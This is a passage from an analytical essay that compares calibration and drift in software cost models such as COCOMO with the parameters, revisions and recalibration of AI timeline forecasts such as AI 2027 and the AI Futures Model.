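This is good evidence against always preferring the smaller model, but it has weaknesses. Boehm's 63 projects are part of the data behind COCOMO II, so the score of 3 partly measures fit. All the projects came with ratings for the attributes Boehm had chosen. He was also one of the authors, and the paper acknowledges that their biases led them to pick COCOMO as the main method, although they deliberately included very different rivals. The size-only method was also crude, and a curve fitted to size might have done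 better, particularly for projects much larger or smaller than the others.

ATLM's results are the most useful for judging whether large models are a mistake. It used much the same attributes as COCOMO II, but its errors were two to twenty-five times as large. COCOMO II came with parameter values based on 161 projects and expert opinion, while ATLM had to estimate them from 16 to 92 projects. As Menzies and colleagues describe it, ATLM also adds the attributes' effects instead of multiplying them, which may account for some of its error.

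They also tested whether COCOMO needs such detailed inputs. They reduced its six-point rating scale to three points (below average, average and above average) and re-estimated only a and b, using just four or eight projects. In some versions they also dropped half or three quarters of the attributes other than size. They concluded that four to eight projects are enough.

However, only four of the twelve results for versions trained on eight projects shared the top rank. On the 93 projects from various organisations, the simplified versions had median errors of 19 to 27, compared with 13 for the full model. On the older NASA projects, though, a version with half the attributes and eight training projects had an error of 13, compared with 14 for the full model. A version trained on the same eight projects with all the attributes had an error of 17.

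Other studies had found that dropping attributes helps. Zhihao Chen, Boehm, Menzies and others found in 2005 that a model should use fewer attributes when there are fewer projects to learn from. The statistician Alan Miller explained that each extra value a regression has to estimate makes its predictions less stable, which can outweigh the benefit of including the attribute when there are few projects. Chen and colleagues describe a procedure by Barbara Kitchenham that keeps only the attributes with a clear effect. They credit it with producing a better model and helping to explain the trouble in the first COCOMO II calibration.

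These findings are compatible with COCOMO II's good results. Dropping attributes helps when all the values have to come from a handful of local projects, but much less when they have already come from a larger body of evidence. AI timeline models are closer to the first case, since many of their parameters have little or no data.

### The curve in AI 2027

The timelines model behind AI 2027 had few data to support its most important curve. One of its two main cases starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The authors did not publish an equation for this curve, so titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked one out. In months, the time taken by n doublings is:

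4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or the requirement. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years. Getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Someone on Reddit tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is sixty billion times shorter. Reaching ten years from there takes 52 doublings, but on this curve they take just under 45 months, only eight months longer.

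AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. It argues that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, not on the calendar. If the horizon were one sixteenth as long today, AI would be four doublings further back on the same curve, so the current doubling time should be 4.5 ÷ 0.9^4, or 6.9 months. The horizon would become infinite after 69 months instead of 45. This answers the objection about the starting point, but it means that anyone who changes the starting horizon must also change the doubling time to match, which the original model left to the user.

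The reply doesn't establish how much shorter each doubling should be than the last. The original model fixed the rate at 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty. Lifland later compared how hard it seemed to go from one-hour to four-hour tasks, from one-week to four-week tasks, and from one-year to four-year tasks. His intuitions implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last for shorter tasks and 30% less for longer ones. He chose a median of 8% for the next model. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months at a rate of 8%, 64 months at 7% and 15 months at 30%.

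The authors had two main reasons for expecting doublings to get easier. An AI that can do every task people can, however long, has an infinite horizon by definition, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. They also think that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, so an AI that acquires these skills should improve on all such tasks at once. These are reasonable arguments for some kind of acceleration, but they don't help much in deciding whether the rate should be 7% or 10%, or whether the acceleration has already begun.

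### Several curves through the same points

METR's measurements were not enough to settle the question either. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them, a version of the AI 2027 curve and one that sped up more gently. Both fitted the 11 data points almost equally well, but for 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

To make the same point more broadly, titotal drew six curves that someone might defend, without endorsing any of them. Each gives one date for a requirement of a month and a half, the value preferred by Lifland's co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic, and another for Lifland's ten years:

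| Assumption about time horizons | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, including help from AI in research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The average growth since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
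| Growth levels off | never | never |

No superhuman coder had appeared by mid-2026, which counts heavily against the first two rows. The other four remain, and their forecasts still range from 2027 to never. Waiting about a year and a half narrowed the choice more than any amount of curve-fitting in 2025 could have.

AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit on its own blog, but disagreed with titotal about what to do next. titotal argued that 11 data points can't support a model with six parameters, let alone the nine or fourteen in the AI 2027 versions. AI Futures Project replied that if it left out something important, such as AI speeding up AI research, it would have to allow for that factor by intuition anyway, and that putting the guess in the model is more transparent because others can criticise it.

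They have a point, since the authors stated the 10% rate openly, which let titotal criticise it. But a mistaken guess is easier to miss inside a large model. The original code set AI's current speedup of research at a factor of 1.1, rising to 8.5 by the time of a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, it used the geometric mean of these factors, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87.

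titotal ran the model backwards to 2022 and found a speed-up of about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing research down. No new data were needed to see that something was wrong. Fixing the mistake would have moved the median date back by nine months. All the corrections that followed from titotal's and another critic's comments, together with a few small ones by the authors, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

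In the model's other method, some of the detail had no direct effect on the result. The authors fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, but the code used the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would reach the top of the benchmark. The authors explained that they had adjusted the fitted dates by judgement, and later made this clearer.

The scenario's dates did not come from the model. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing the scenario, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The timelines forecast came later and mainly explained their reasoning. Its agreement with the scenario and its flaws are therefore both weaker evidence for or against 2027 than they seem.

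### Thirty-three parameters or eight

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought the successor to that model was also too complicated. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them, the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier, could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 Kwa published a version with eight parameters, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It leaves out time horizons and does not treat research taste as a separate skill. It has two equations:

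yearly gain in software efficiency = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

L is human research labour, C is compute, S is the efficiency of the software and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. When f is 50%, people can put all their time into the other half, so their effective labour doubles. When f is 90%, it increases tenfold. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and a higher β makes further improvements harder to find.

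The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into the share of work AI can do. That share is half when effective compute reaches E, and v sets how quickly it rises from there. To go from 50% to 99%, effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about a thousand and 240 million. He assumed that software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes 2.7 years and a 240-million-fold increase takes 7.5. The full model also lets growth speed up as AI does more of the research and slow down as spending on compute levels off.

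Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. He got a date after 2036 only by assuming both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to software research. He concluded that the AI Futures Model's results hold even when the model is simplified considerably, and that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

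The agreement would be more impressive if the models were independent. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, chose its spending and labour trends to resemble others in the field, and described his parameter values as educated guesses. He spent about 15 hours on it. But he did show that getting a date in the early 2030s doesn't take dozens of parameters, and that with eight it is possible to see which ones matter (v and β in his model).

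A model with few parameters can still be wrong. Kwa chose conservative assumptions, including that AI never fully automates the research and that time horizons don't grow superexponentially. If these assumptions are too cautious, his forecast date is too late. He also could not test the model on earlier years, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

### Three parameters

The simple version of the uplift method has only three inputs: u, the factor by which AI speeds up coding today; U, the factor at which a company would have an Automated Coder; and D, the time in which the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles. The wait is:

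D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

With Kokotajlo's values of 2, 20 and 5 months, this gives the 21 months worked out earlier. If AI speeds up coding only 1.2-fold today, the gain starts at 0.2 and needs 6.6 doublings, or 33 months. Someone who thinks today's gain is a fifth of Kokotajlo's figure therefore expects the Automated Coder only a year later. A mistake in D changes the forecast more. If the gain doubles every ten months instead of every five, Kokotajlo's 21 months become 42.

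With so few inputs, anyone can check the arithmetic and see which disagreements matter. Adding 21 months to August 2026 gives May 2028, half a year later than the date Kokotajlo gave that August with the help of the full model. The 30 additional parameters therefore changed his forecast much less than one doubtful value for D would have.

The simple version still assumes that the gain keeps doubling, which isn't one of its three inputs. If the gain rose by the same amount every five months, from 1 to 2 and then to 3, it would take 90 months to reach the required 19. Kokotajlo took his growth rate mainly from two staff surveys seven months apart, and two data points fit linear growth as well as they fit exponential growth.

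## Does recalibrating a model to local or recent data repair it?

Users can change a model's parameter values when its predictions are wrong, however many parameters it has. A software firm can refit COCOMO to its own finished projects, which seems an obvious remedy for errors as large as those Kemerer found. AI forecasters have no equivalent of finished projects, so they refit their models to the latest measurements of AI progress.

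### Refitting the constants

The simplest recalibration changes only the leading constant, a. As in the earlier example with three projects, the firm multiplies a by the average ratio of actual effort to the standard estimate. Because the model multiplies its factors together, the natural average is the geometric mean (for five projects, the fifth root of the product of the ratios).

Here are five invented projects, in the order the firm finished them, with effort in person-months:

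| Project | Standard estimate | Actual effort | Actual ÷ estimate | Estimate after refitting a | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 50 | 25% | 38% |
| 2 | 160 | 50 | 0.31 | 80 | 220% | 60% |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 400 | 160 | 0.40 | 200 | 150% | 25% |
| 5 | 800 | 500 | 0.63 | 400 | 60% | 20% |

The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.5, so the firm halves the coefficient a, from 2.8 to 1.4 for embedded software. The average error falls from 111% to 29%.

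All of that gain comes from removing the bias that the five estimates shared. The scatter is exactly as large as before. The standard estimate was 3.2 times the actual effort for project 2 and 1.25 times for project 1. After refitting, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.625, which differ by the same factor of 2.56. The estimate for project 1 got worse, because that project was the least typical of the firm's work.

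A firm can also re-estimate the exponent, b, by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of size and effort. This helps if the error grows or shrinks with program size. If these five projects are all embedded and have average ratings, the fitted exponent is 1.17 instead of 1.20, and the average error stays at 29%.

The 29% again measures only fit. If the firm refits *a* on four projects at a time and estimates the fifth, the average error is 36%. That is still a third of the error before recalibration, so recalibration is well worth doing for this firm. But collecting more projects would add little. With this much scatter, an estimate for a new project is typically off by a factor of 1.50 after refitting *a* on five projects and 1.46 after refitting it on twenty.

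### The Air Force studies

Between 1995 and 1997, ten master's students at the US Air Force Institute of Technology tested whether calibration works on real projects. Daniel Ferens and David Christensen summarise the students' theses in the 2000 *Cost Estimation* issue of CrossTalk, an American defence software journal.

Most earlier studies had tested a calibrated model only on the projects used to calibrate it, which was a reason to distrust their results. In 1991 Gerald Ourada calibrated REVIC, the Air Force's version of COCOMO, on half of a set of 28 military ground projects. The model's estimates came within 30% of the actual figure for 57% of the projects in that half, but for only 28% of those in the other half.

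The students calibrated nine models, including SLIM and COCOMO II. Most of the students used a database of more than 2,500 programs from the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center, which they grouped by type of software, such as avionics or signal processing. The 1995 students usually calibrated on two thirds of the programs in each group and tested on the rest. The 1996 students split each group in half. By 1997, students were drawing many random splits and averaging the results, which makes better use of a small group of programs.

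These are some of the results on held-out projects:

| Model and software | Held-out projects | Average error before | Average error after | Within 25% before | Within 25% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASET, military ground | 24 | 1,004% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| SoftCost-OO, European ground support for space | 25 | 305% | 67% | 8% | 36% |
| PRICE-S, military ground | 11 | 30% | 29% | 36% | 36% |
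| SEER-SEM, signal processing | 7 | 154% | 210% | 29% | 43% |
| CHECKPOINT, assembly language | 11 | 83% | 205% | 9% | 18% |
| COCOMO II, command and control | a fifth of 12, five times | 39% | 33% | 30% | 40% |
| SAGE, one contractor | 2 of 17, repeatedly | 37% | 47% | 33% | 14% |

SASET showed the same pattern as the invented firm's model, but more strongly. Its estimates were about ten times too high on average before calibration, which removed most of that overestimate. But none of the 24 estimates was within 25% of the actual figure, either before or after calibration.

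Ferens and Christensen conclude that calibration did not improve most of the models, and that the models generally came within 25% of the actual values no more than about half the time. The first conclusion is a little harsh. Calibration rarely made a model accurate, but it reduced the average error in 32 of the article's 51 before-and-after comparisons, left it unchanged in six and raised it in 13.

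The one apparent exception was CHECKPOINT, a model based on function points. In 1996 it met a demanding standard of accuracy on nearly every group of projects, and on four of the groups its average error was below 10% even before calibration. That is hard to believe, because Boehm found that a project's recorded effort can change by 20% depending on what counts as a person-month. A year later another student tested CHECKPOINT on a different Air Force database, with a better method, and it met the standard on none of the ten groups. Ferens and Christensen could not explain the difference. Excluding the 1996 CHECKPOINT results, at least half the calibrated estimates were within 25% in only seven of 43 comparisons, and two of those seven had a single held-out project.

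Ferens and Christensen suspected a problem with the data. The Space and Missile database doesn't identify the contractors, so each group probably mixed firms with very different ways of working. The second database did identify them, so SAGE could be calibrated for one contractor at a time. The average error fell for two contractors and rose for the third. Ferens and Christensen suggest that even a single company may not develop all its programs in the same way.

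### A firm's own data or everyone's?

Briand and colleagues found that a model built from one company's own projects was no more accurate than models built from many companies' pooled projects. They used data on 206 business projects from 26 companies in Finland. One company had supplied about a third of the projects, enough to build a model from them alone. The result surprised the researchers. If local calibration works because each firm is different, the company's own model should have been more accurate.

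The Finnish data were unusually clean. All the companies recorded their projects with the same software tool and definitions, and the database's managers contacted each company to check its data. All the projects were business applications. Much of what local calibration corrects elsewhere may therefore be differences in definitions and type of software, rather than anything special about a firm. The models also used standard attributes, so the result does not show whether a company could do better by recording things that matter only to it.

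Boehm's group also found a small benefit, reporting in the same issue of CrossTalk that calibrating COCOMO II to each organisation raised the share of estimates within 30% of actual effort from 75% to 80%. The model's general constants already came from those organisations' projects, which probably left less to correct. Jørgensen's review, however, found that models calibrated to an organisation did better against experts than uncalibrated ones did. This evidence is consistent with calibration being much more valuable when a model comes from a different kind of work.

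None of this research establishes a minimum number of local projects, and no number would remove the scatter. The 1995 students had a working rule not to test a model on a group of fewer than nine, and the student who calibrated COCOMO II had a similar rule of at least twelve. Menzies and colleagues thought four to eight were enough, which is plausible for refitting one or two constants.

### The 2025 update of Davidson's model

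Davidson's model originally put full automation of the economy at around 2040. An update published in 2025 kept the form of the model and changed two sets of numbers:

| Change | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement, based on what AI can already do | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

One change alone brings the date forward by about five years, and the other by about eight. Together they bring it forward by about eleven years rather than thirteen, because a lower requirement saves less time when effective compute is growing faster.

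The first change raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's settings to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's empirical estimates for training compute and algorithms.

The model calculates algorithmic progress from the growth of research inputs and the returns to research, so the author still had to choose which to change to match the measured 3-fold gain a year. The author raised input growth from 18% to 140% a year and left the returns at 1.25 doublings in efficiency per doubling of inputs. Keeping input growth at 18% and raising the returns to 6.6 doublings would also have matched the measurement.

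If cumulative inputs rise tenfold once AI does the research, efficiency rises 18-fold with the lower returns and more than four-million-fold with the higher ones. The author kept the lower value, 1.25, because other research by Epoch AI supported it. That choice seems right, but the growth measurement alone could not have shown which value was correct.

The second change is a judgement by the author, who guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development tasks, and put their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. On Davidson's curve, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1% of them. Placing the 2024 systems on that curve gives a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP for full automation, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's 10^36.

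The author had some evidence for the 2.5%, including METR's tests and interviews with AI researchers, but admitted that the figure was hard to ground empirically. The exact percentage matters little, because a guess of 1% would raise the requirement fivefold, which adds only eight months at 12-fold annual growth. Widening the gap from six orders of magnitude to eight would add 22 months. So the new requirement depends mostly on Davidson's gap, for which he had no direct data. The author was like a firm that refits the coefficient *a* to a single project whose actual effort it had to guess.

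Better data could replace the guess. In the update's central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of research and development tasks by the end of 2026 and half of them by the end of 2027. According to Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic recently published a graph of how the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed. When they extrapolate that graph, they get a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027.

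### Nineteen months of revisions

The AI Futures Project has recalibrated more often than anyone else in the field. The table gives the median forecasts of its two best-known forecasters. The milestone is a superhuman coder in the first row, the Automated Coder in the next three, and a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder, in the last.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
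|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | new model, with less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | coding uplift and revenue added as methods |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

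Before the first row, Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post that announced it.

The forecasts moved later during 2025. By July, Lifland's median for an AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work was 2033, after he had corrected mistakes in the timelines model and accounted for evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. By November, early results from a new model had moved his median to 2035. When that model came out in December, the AI Futures Project attributed its later dates in significant part to assuming that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding. Kokotajlo said in a reply on the project's blog that his own forecast had moved roughly from 2027 to 2029.

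The AI Futures Project based its April 2026 revision on both measurement and judgement, and listed the two separately. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon tests, and the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered from three years to one the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

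If the horizon starts at one hour and the doubling time stays constant, reaching three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. The faster rate, which is the change based mainly on data, therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction. But Opus 4.6 influenced both changes, since it helped confirm the faster trend and also led Kokotajlo to lower the requirement.

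Lifland and colleagues presented the August revision as a better method that happened to give slightly earlier dates. They also clarified that their forecast assumed AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible. They had left this vague before, so the August dates may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones.

Until August, new evidence moved the two men's dates without bringing them closer together. Their medians were a little over two years apart in December, two years in April and 26 months in August. They used the same data but disagreed about the parameters that each had to judge. As with the five software projects, recalibration shifted all the estimates but left the differences between them.

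In November, Lifland and colleagues recalibrated by a different method. They kept the AI Futures Model and its ranges of parameter values, ran it many times, and threw out every run that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median moved later, because the runs that matched the November figure had typically shown faster growth than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November.

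This filter is a form of the Bayesian calibration that Boehm's group used for COCOMO II, with the ranges of parameter values as the prior. It works well when the data fall near the middle of the model's predictions, but here they fell at the edge. Kokotajlo's August settings gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would pass the filter. Those runs combine extreme parameter values, which forecasters usually choose with less care than their medians. If the form of the model is wrong, the filter will still produce a date from the runs that are least wrong.

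Lifland and colleagues also made simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They concluded that the milestone will probably come in 2027, which is more cautious than the filtered model's estimate of February.

### Learning, or fitting the last data point?

Suppose the invented software firm had adjusted its formula after every project. It could have used only the latest ratio, multiplying standard estimates by 0.31 after project 2 and by 0.50 after project 3, or it could have used the average of all the ratios so far. Both methods give the same bad estimate for project 2, because only one project came before it. For projects 3 to 5, the average error is 33% using the latest ratio, about twice the 16% using the running average.

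This is because its ratios vary without any trend. If its programmers were steadily getting faster, the old projects would be misleading and the latest one would be the best guide. How far to adjust a forecast after a surprise therefore depends on how much of it is noise and how much is real change. The software firm can find out by checking both rules against its next few projects, but a forecaster of transformative AI has to check them against intermediate measurements.

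In the same reply about his change of date, Kokotajlo of AI Futures said he was eager to compare the model with real data on how much AI speeds up research before full automation. METR's report supplied that data, which contradicted both the model and the main reason for the December revision. The revision had moved the dates later by assuming a smaller speed-up at this stage. If METR is right, the revision made the forecast worse even though it fixed real faults in the old model.

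Lifland and colleagues looked for causes of the miss, such as wrong parameter values and missing parts of the model, but reached no strong conclusions. That limits what recalibration can do. If AI is making researchers far more productive, the faster pace should continue and probably increase. But Tadepalli expects that extra computing power for experiments explains roughly as much of Anthropic's acceleration as help from AI does. That part of the acceleration could fade when computing power stops growing so fast. Both accounts are consistent with the November figure, but they imply different dates.

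Tadepalli also calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric" and gives an example of evidence on the other side. Google DeepMind's public models caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's in the autumn, even though its own results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. He argues that DeepMind should have fallen further behind if help from AI were already decisive. He grants that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models, which makes this evidence weak, but a forecaster who takes METR's report into account should also include it.

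The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but thinks many people who made large jumps in November were making up for reacting too slowly before, not learning too much from one report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months, and he asks whether forecasters are really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

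The AI Futures Project argues for frequent updates because evidence about AI now arrives every few months and people are making decisions that depend on it. In April it planned to revise its forecasts every quarter, and it reminded readers that it had promised to move "in both directions". In 2025 it moved them later, and in 2026 earlier. This answers the charge that the group only moves towards alarm, although a forecaster reacting to noise would also move both ways. The group can also point to the dated predictions in its AI 2027 scenario. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it made them concrete and falsifiable so that it could later use them as another way of forecasting.

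The April update is useful because it gives reasons along with its dates. It lists its changes one by one, so a reader who accepts METR's new data but is less impressed by Opus 4.6 can put the requirement back to three years and see how much of the change in the dates remains. Testing the November update requires new evidence, because METR's estimate was used to set the model's parameters and so cannot also confirm them. The wait for that evidence will be short, because the filtered model puts half its probability before the end of February 2027.

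## What happens to a fitted model when the practice it describes changes?

Recalibration works best when new cases resemble those used to refit the model. If people change how they build software or train AI, a formula that once gave good estimates can become inaccurate, even if it was fitted correctly. Such a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and its output is called drift.

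### Three kinds of drift

Sometimes the inputs move outside the range of the data behind the model, where the formula still produces a number but nobody has checked it. Sometimes the constants change, so the same inputs now go with a different result. And sometimes people still count lines of code or FLOP, but the count no longer represents what it used to.

| What changes | Software example | AI example |
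|---|---|---|
| Inputs leave the fitted range | coding tools much better than the top rating in COCOMO's table | time horizons of years, extrapolated from tasks that take hours |
| Constants change | programmers need less work for the same number of lines | time horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every seven |
| The measure changes its meaning | lines of code, once firms buy components or AI writes the program | training compute, once a model can also do better by thinking for longer |

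A firm can't tell from one bad estimate which of these has happened. Suppose COCOMO gives 400 person-months for a project that takes 200. If the team had better tools than any in the table, the firm should add a new rating. If all programmers now work twice as fast, it should halve *a*. If much of the code came from elsewhere, it should count size differently. Each correction would fix this estimate, but they would give different estimates for the next project. If the firm halves *a* when the cause was borrowed code, it will estimate only half the work needed for a program that its staff write from scratch.

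### Why Boehm's group replaced the first COCOMO

*Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* (Boehm, Clark and colleagues, 1995) describes the projects behind the first COCOMO as mostly custom software built to a specification. In the late 1970s the one preferred way to run a project was the "waterfall" process, in which a team settles the requirements, then designs the program, then writes it. By the 1990s COCOMO worked less and less well for business software, object-oriented software, and programs that firms developed in repeated cycles or assembled from commercial components.

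Reuse and bought-in components make it unclear which code to count. Take an embedded program of 100 KSLOC, of which 60 come from an earlier product. The original COCOMO formula gives 703 person-months if the firm counts every line, and 234 if it counts only the 40 KSLOC of new code. The right answer is probably in between, because the team still has to understand, adapt and test the old code. COCOMO II therefore uses a nonlinear formula to adjust the size for reuse.

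Repeated cycles cause the opposite problem. A team that builds a version, shows it to users and revises it will throw away some of its code. The finished program is shorter than all the code the team wrote, so its length understates the work. COCOMO II adjusts for this too, and Boehm's group calls the adjustment "breakage".

The group also stopped relying on one measure of size. For small applications that a team can assemble in a few weeks or months, COCOMO II counts screens, reports and program modules, each weighted by difficulty. In a study of 19 software projects at an investment bank, this count explained 73% of the variation in effort, compared with 76% for function points. For larger systems at an early stage, COCOMO II uses function points and a handful of multipliers. It uses lines of code and the full set of 17 multipliers only after the team has settled on a design.

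*An Analysis of Trends in Productivity and Cost Drivers over Years* (Nguyen, Huang and Boehm, 2010) lists the main upgrades as new equation forms, cost drivers and parameter values. Because all three changed at once, comparing the two models can't show how much of the trouble came from each kind of drift.

The estimates for an average project changed little. For a program of 100 KSLOC with every attribute rated average, COCOMO II gives 465 person-months, while the 1981 version gave 403 in organic mode and 521 in semidetached mode. The effort per line of new code therefore seems to have been fairly stable. Programmers may still have become more productive, since an "average" project in 2000 had better tools than one in 1981, and a line in a newer language may do more.

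### Old constants on newer projects

COCOMO II's constants date from 2000. When Menzies and colleagues applied them to projects from 1970 to 2010, no rival method ranked above them. This result doesn't rule out drift, because a ranking only compares methods with each other, and all of them might have become less accurate.

Menzies and colleagues also list the ratings, size and actual effort of the 17 newest NASA projects, so anyone can run the formula on them. It comes within 30% of the actual effort for about 40% of these projects, compared with 75% of the projects used to help set its constants. Most of the newer projects took more work than the formula predicts, and the typical one took about a third more.

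Better tools should have made the old constants' estimates too high, so the underestimates may have more to do with how NASA works than with the passage of time. The constants did much better on the 93 projects from various organisations, which run up to 2005.

One likely reason for their stability is that changes in practice can enter the model as changes in the ratings. According to Menzies and colleagues, the highest possible estimate for a program of a given size is about 856 × KSLOC^0.25 times the lowest, or about 2,700 times for 100 KSLOC. One of COCOMO II's ratings, for example, is based on the share of available memory the program needs, because fitting a program into too little memory takes extra work. As memory got cheaper, more projects could get the rating that adds nothing to the estimate, as most of the 17 NASA projects did. The multiplier for tight memory could therefore stay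 the same while fewer projects needed it.

Other ratings are relative. The top rating for analysts goes to the best 10%, so some analysts will always be at the top of the scale and none will be beyond it. The drawback is that if all analysts improve together, their ratings will stay the same, so the constant a will have to change to account for the improvement.

How people collected the data probably mattered too. All the projects had ratings in COCOMO's format, and COCOMO II defines a person-month as 152 hours. Menzies and colleagues conclude that how people collect data matters more than which method they apply to it.

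Slow drift is also hard to detect because productivity varies so much between projects. The 17 NASA projects ranged from 37 to 526 lines per person-month, a fourteenfold difference. If productivity rose 3% a year, it would rise by only about a third in a decade.

A firm that suspects drift could refit its model to recent projects only, which removes out-of-date projects but leaves fewer to average over. Suppose a firm finishes five projects a year, the effort per line falls by 3% a year, and individual projects typically differ from the trend by a factor of 1.44. If the firm sets a from the last four years of projects, its typical error will be about 10%. Using only the last year raises the error to nearly 20%, mostly because of chance differences between projects. Using twenty years raises it to about 35%, mostly because the old projects are out of date. If the effort per line fell by a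 quarter each year, the firm would do best to use only the last year or so.

### When AI writes the code

Cost models could remain useful through gradual change partly because a line of code always represented some human work. AI has weakened the link between the amount of code and the work behind it. Luo and Guo (2026), in *AI-Era Software Developer Productivity and Performance Metrics*, warn that counts of code can rise even when the firm delivers no more, because people still have to review the code. As code takes less work to produce, checking and combining it become a larger part of the job.

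Ordinary cost estimation offers a partial remedy. The US Government Accountability Office's *Estimating Software Development Effort* divides a program's size by a productivity factor that can differ for new, reused and automatically generated code. If staff write 500 lines a month, a 20,000-line program takes 40 person-months. If AI agents write 15,000 of those lines and staff can check 3,000 a month, the estimate falls to 15 person-months, with 10 for writing the remaining lines and 5 for checking. But a wordier agent might need 30,000 lines instead of 15,000 for the same features, which would raise the estimate to 20. Whether the real work also rises depends on how closely people read the extra code.

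Some teachers think new coefficients will be enough. Frostburg State University's *Lecture 12* says AI "invalidates the coefficients, not the equations". But it also gives an example in which the same 1,000 lines can take two days or twenty, depending on who prompted the AI and how much checking the code needed. If that is typical, new coefficients won't help much, because the tenfold spread would remain.

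The accompanying slides, Frostburg State University's *Lecture Twelve* (2026), note that the 161 projects behind COCOMO II all came before AI assistance. They say the multipliers for tools, experience with the type of application and experience with the platform no longer cover the right range. COCOMO II's own numbers support this, since moving the tools rating from average to the top cuts the estimate by only 22%. To represent AI that halves the work, a user would have to give the project top ratings on all three attributes, which together multiply the estimate by 0.54. The user then couldn't raise the experience ratings any further for a team that really was experienced.

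According to the lecture, function points should remain usable because they don't depend on a program's length. The firm would still need to find out how much work each point takes with AI.

The programmer Willison (2026) argues in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code* that lines of code can still sometimes indicate productivity with coding agents, because there used to be a hard limit on how many an engineer could write. Line counts are a reasonable way to notice that someone has become much faster, but they are less helpful for estimating a project in advance, when nobody knows how many lines the agents will write.

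Cost estimators have a similar problem with projects that build AI systems. In *Cost Estimation Guidance for AI Software Development Projects*, Minkiewicz (2025) told a cost-estimating workshop that the technology was changing so fast that history was "not necessarily relevant". She described her proposed framework as half lessons from past projects and half common sense, and asked for volunteers to share project data.

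New data on AI-assisted coding may also be hard to collect, because measuring how much AI helps programmers gets harder as they come to depend on it. METR's study of coding uplift had developers do some tasks without AI for comparison, but 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The tasks they held back are probably the ones where AI helps most.

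### Faster trends and new measures

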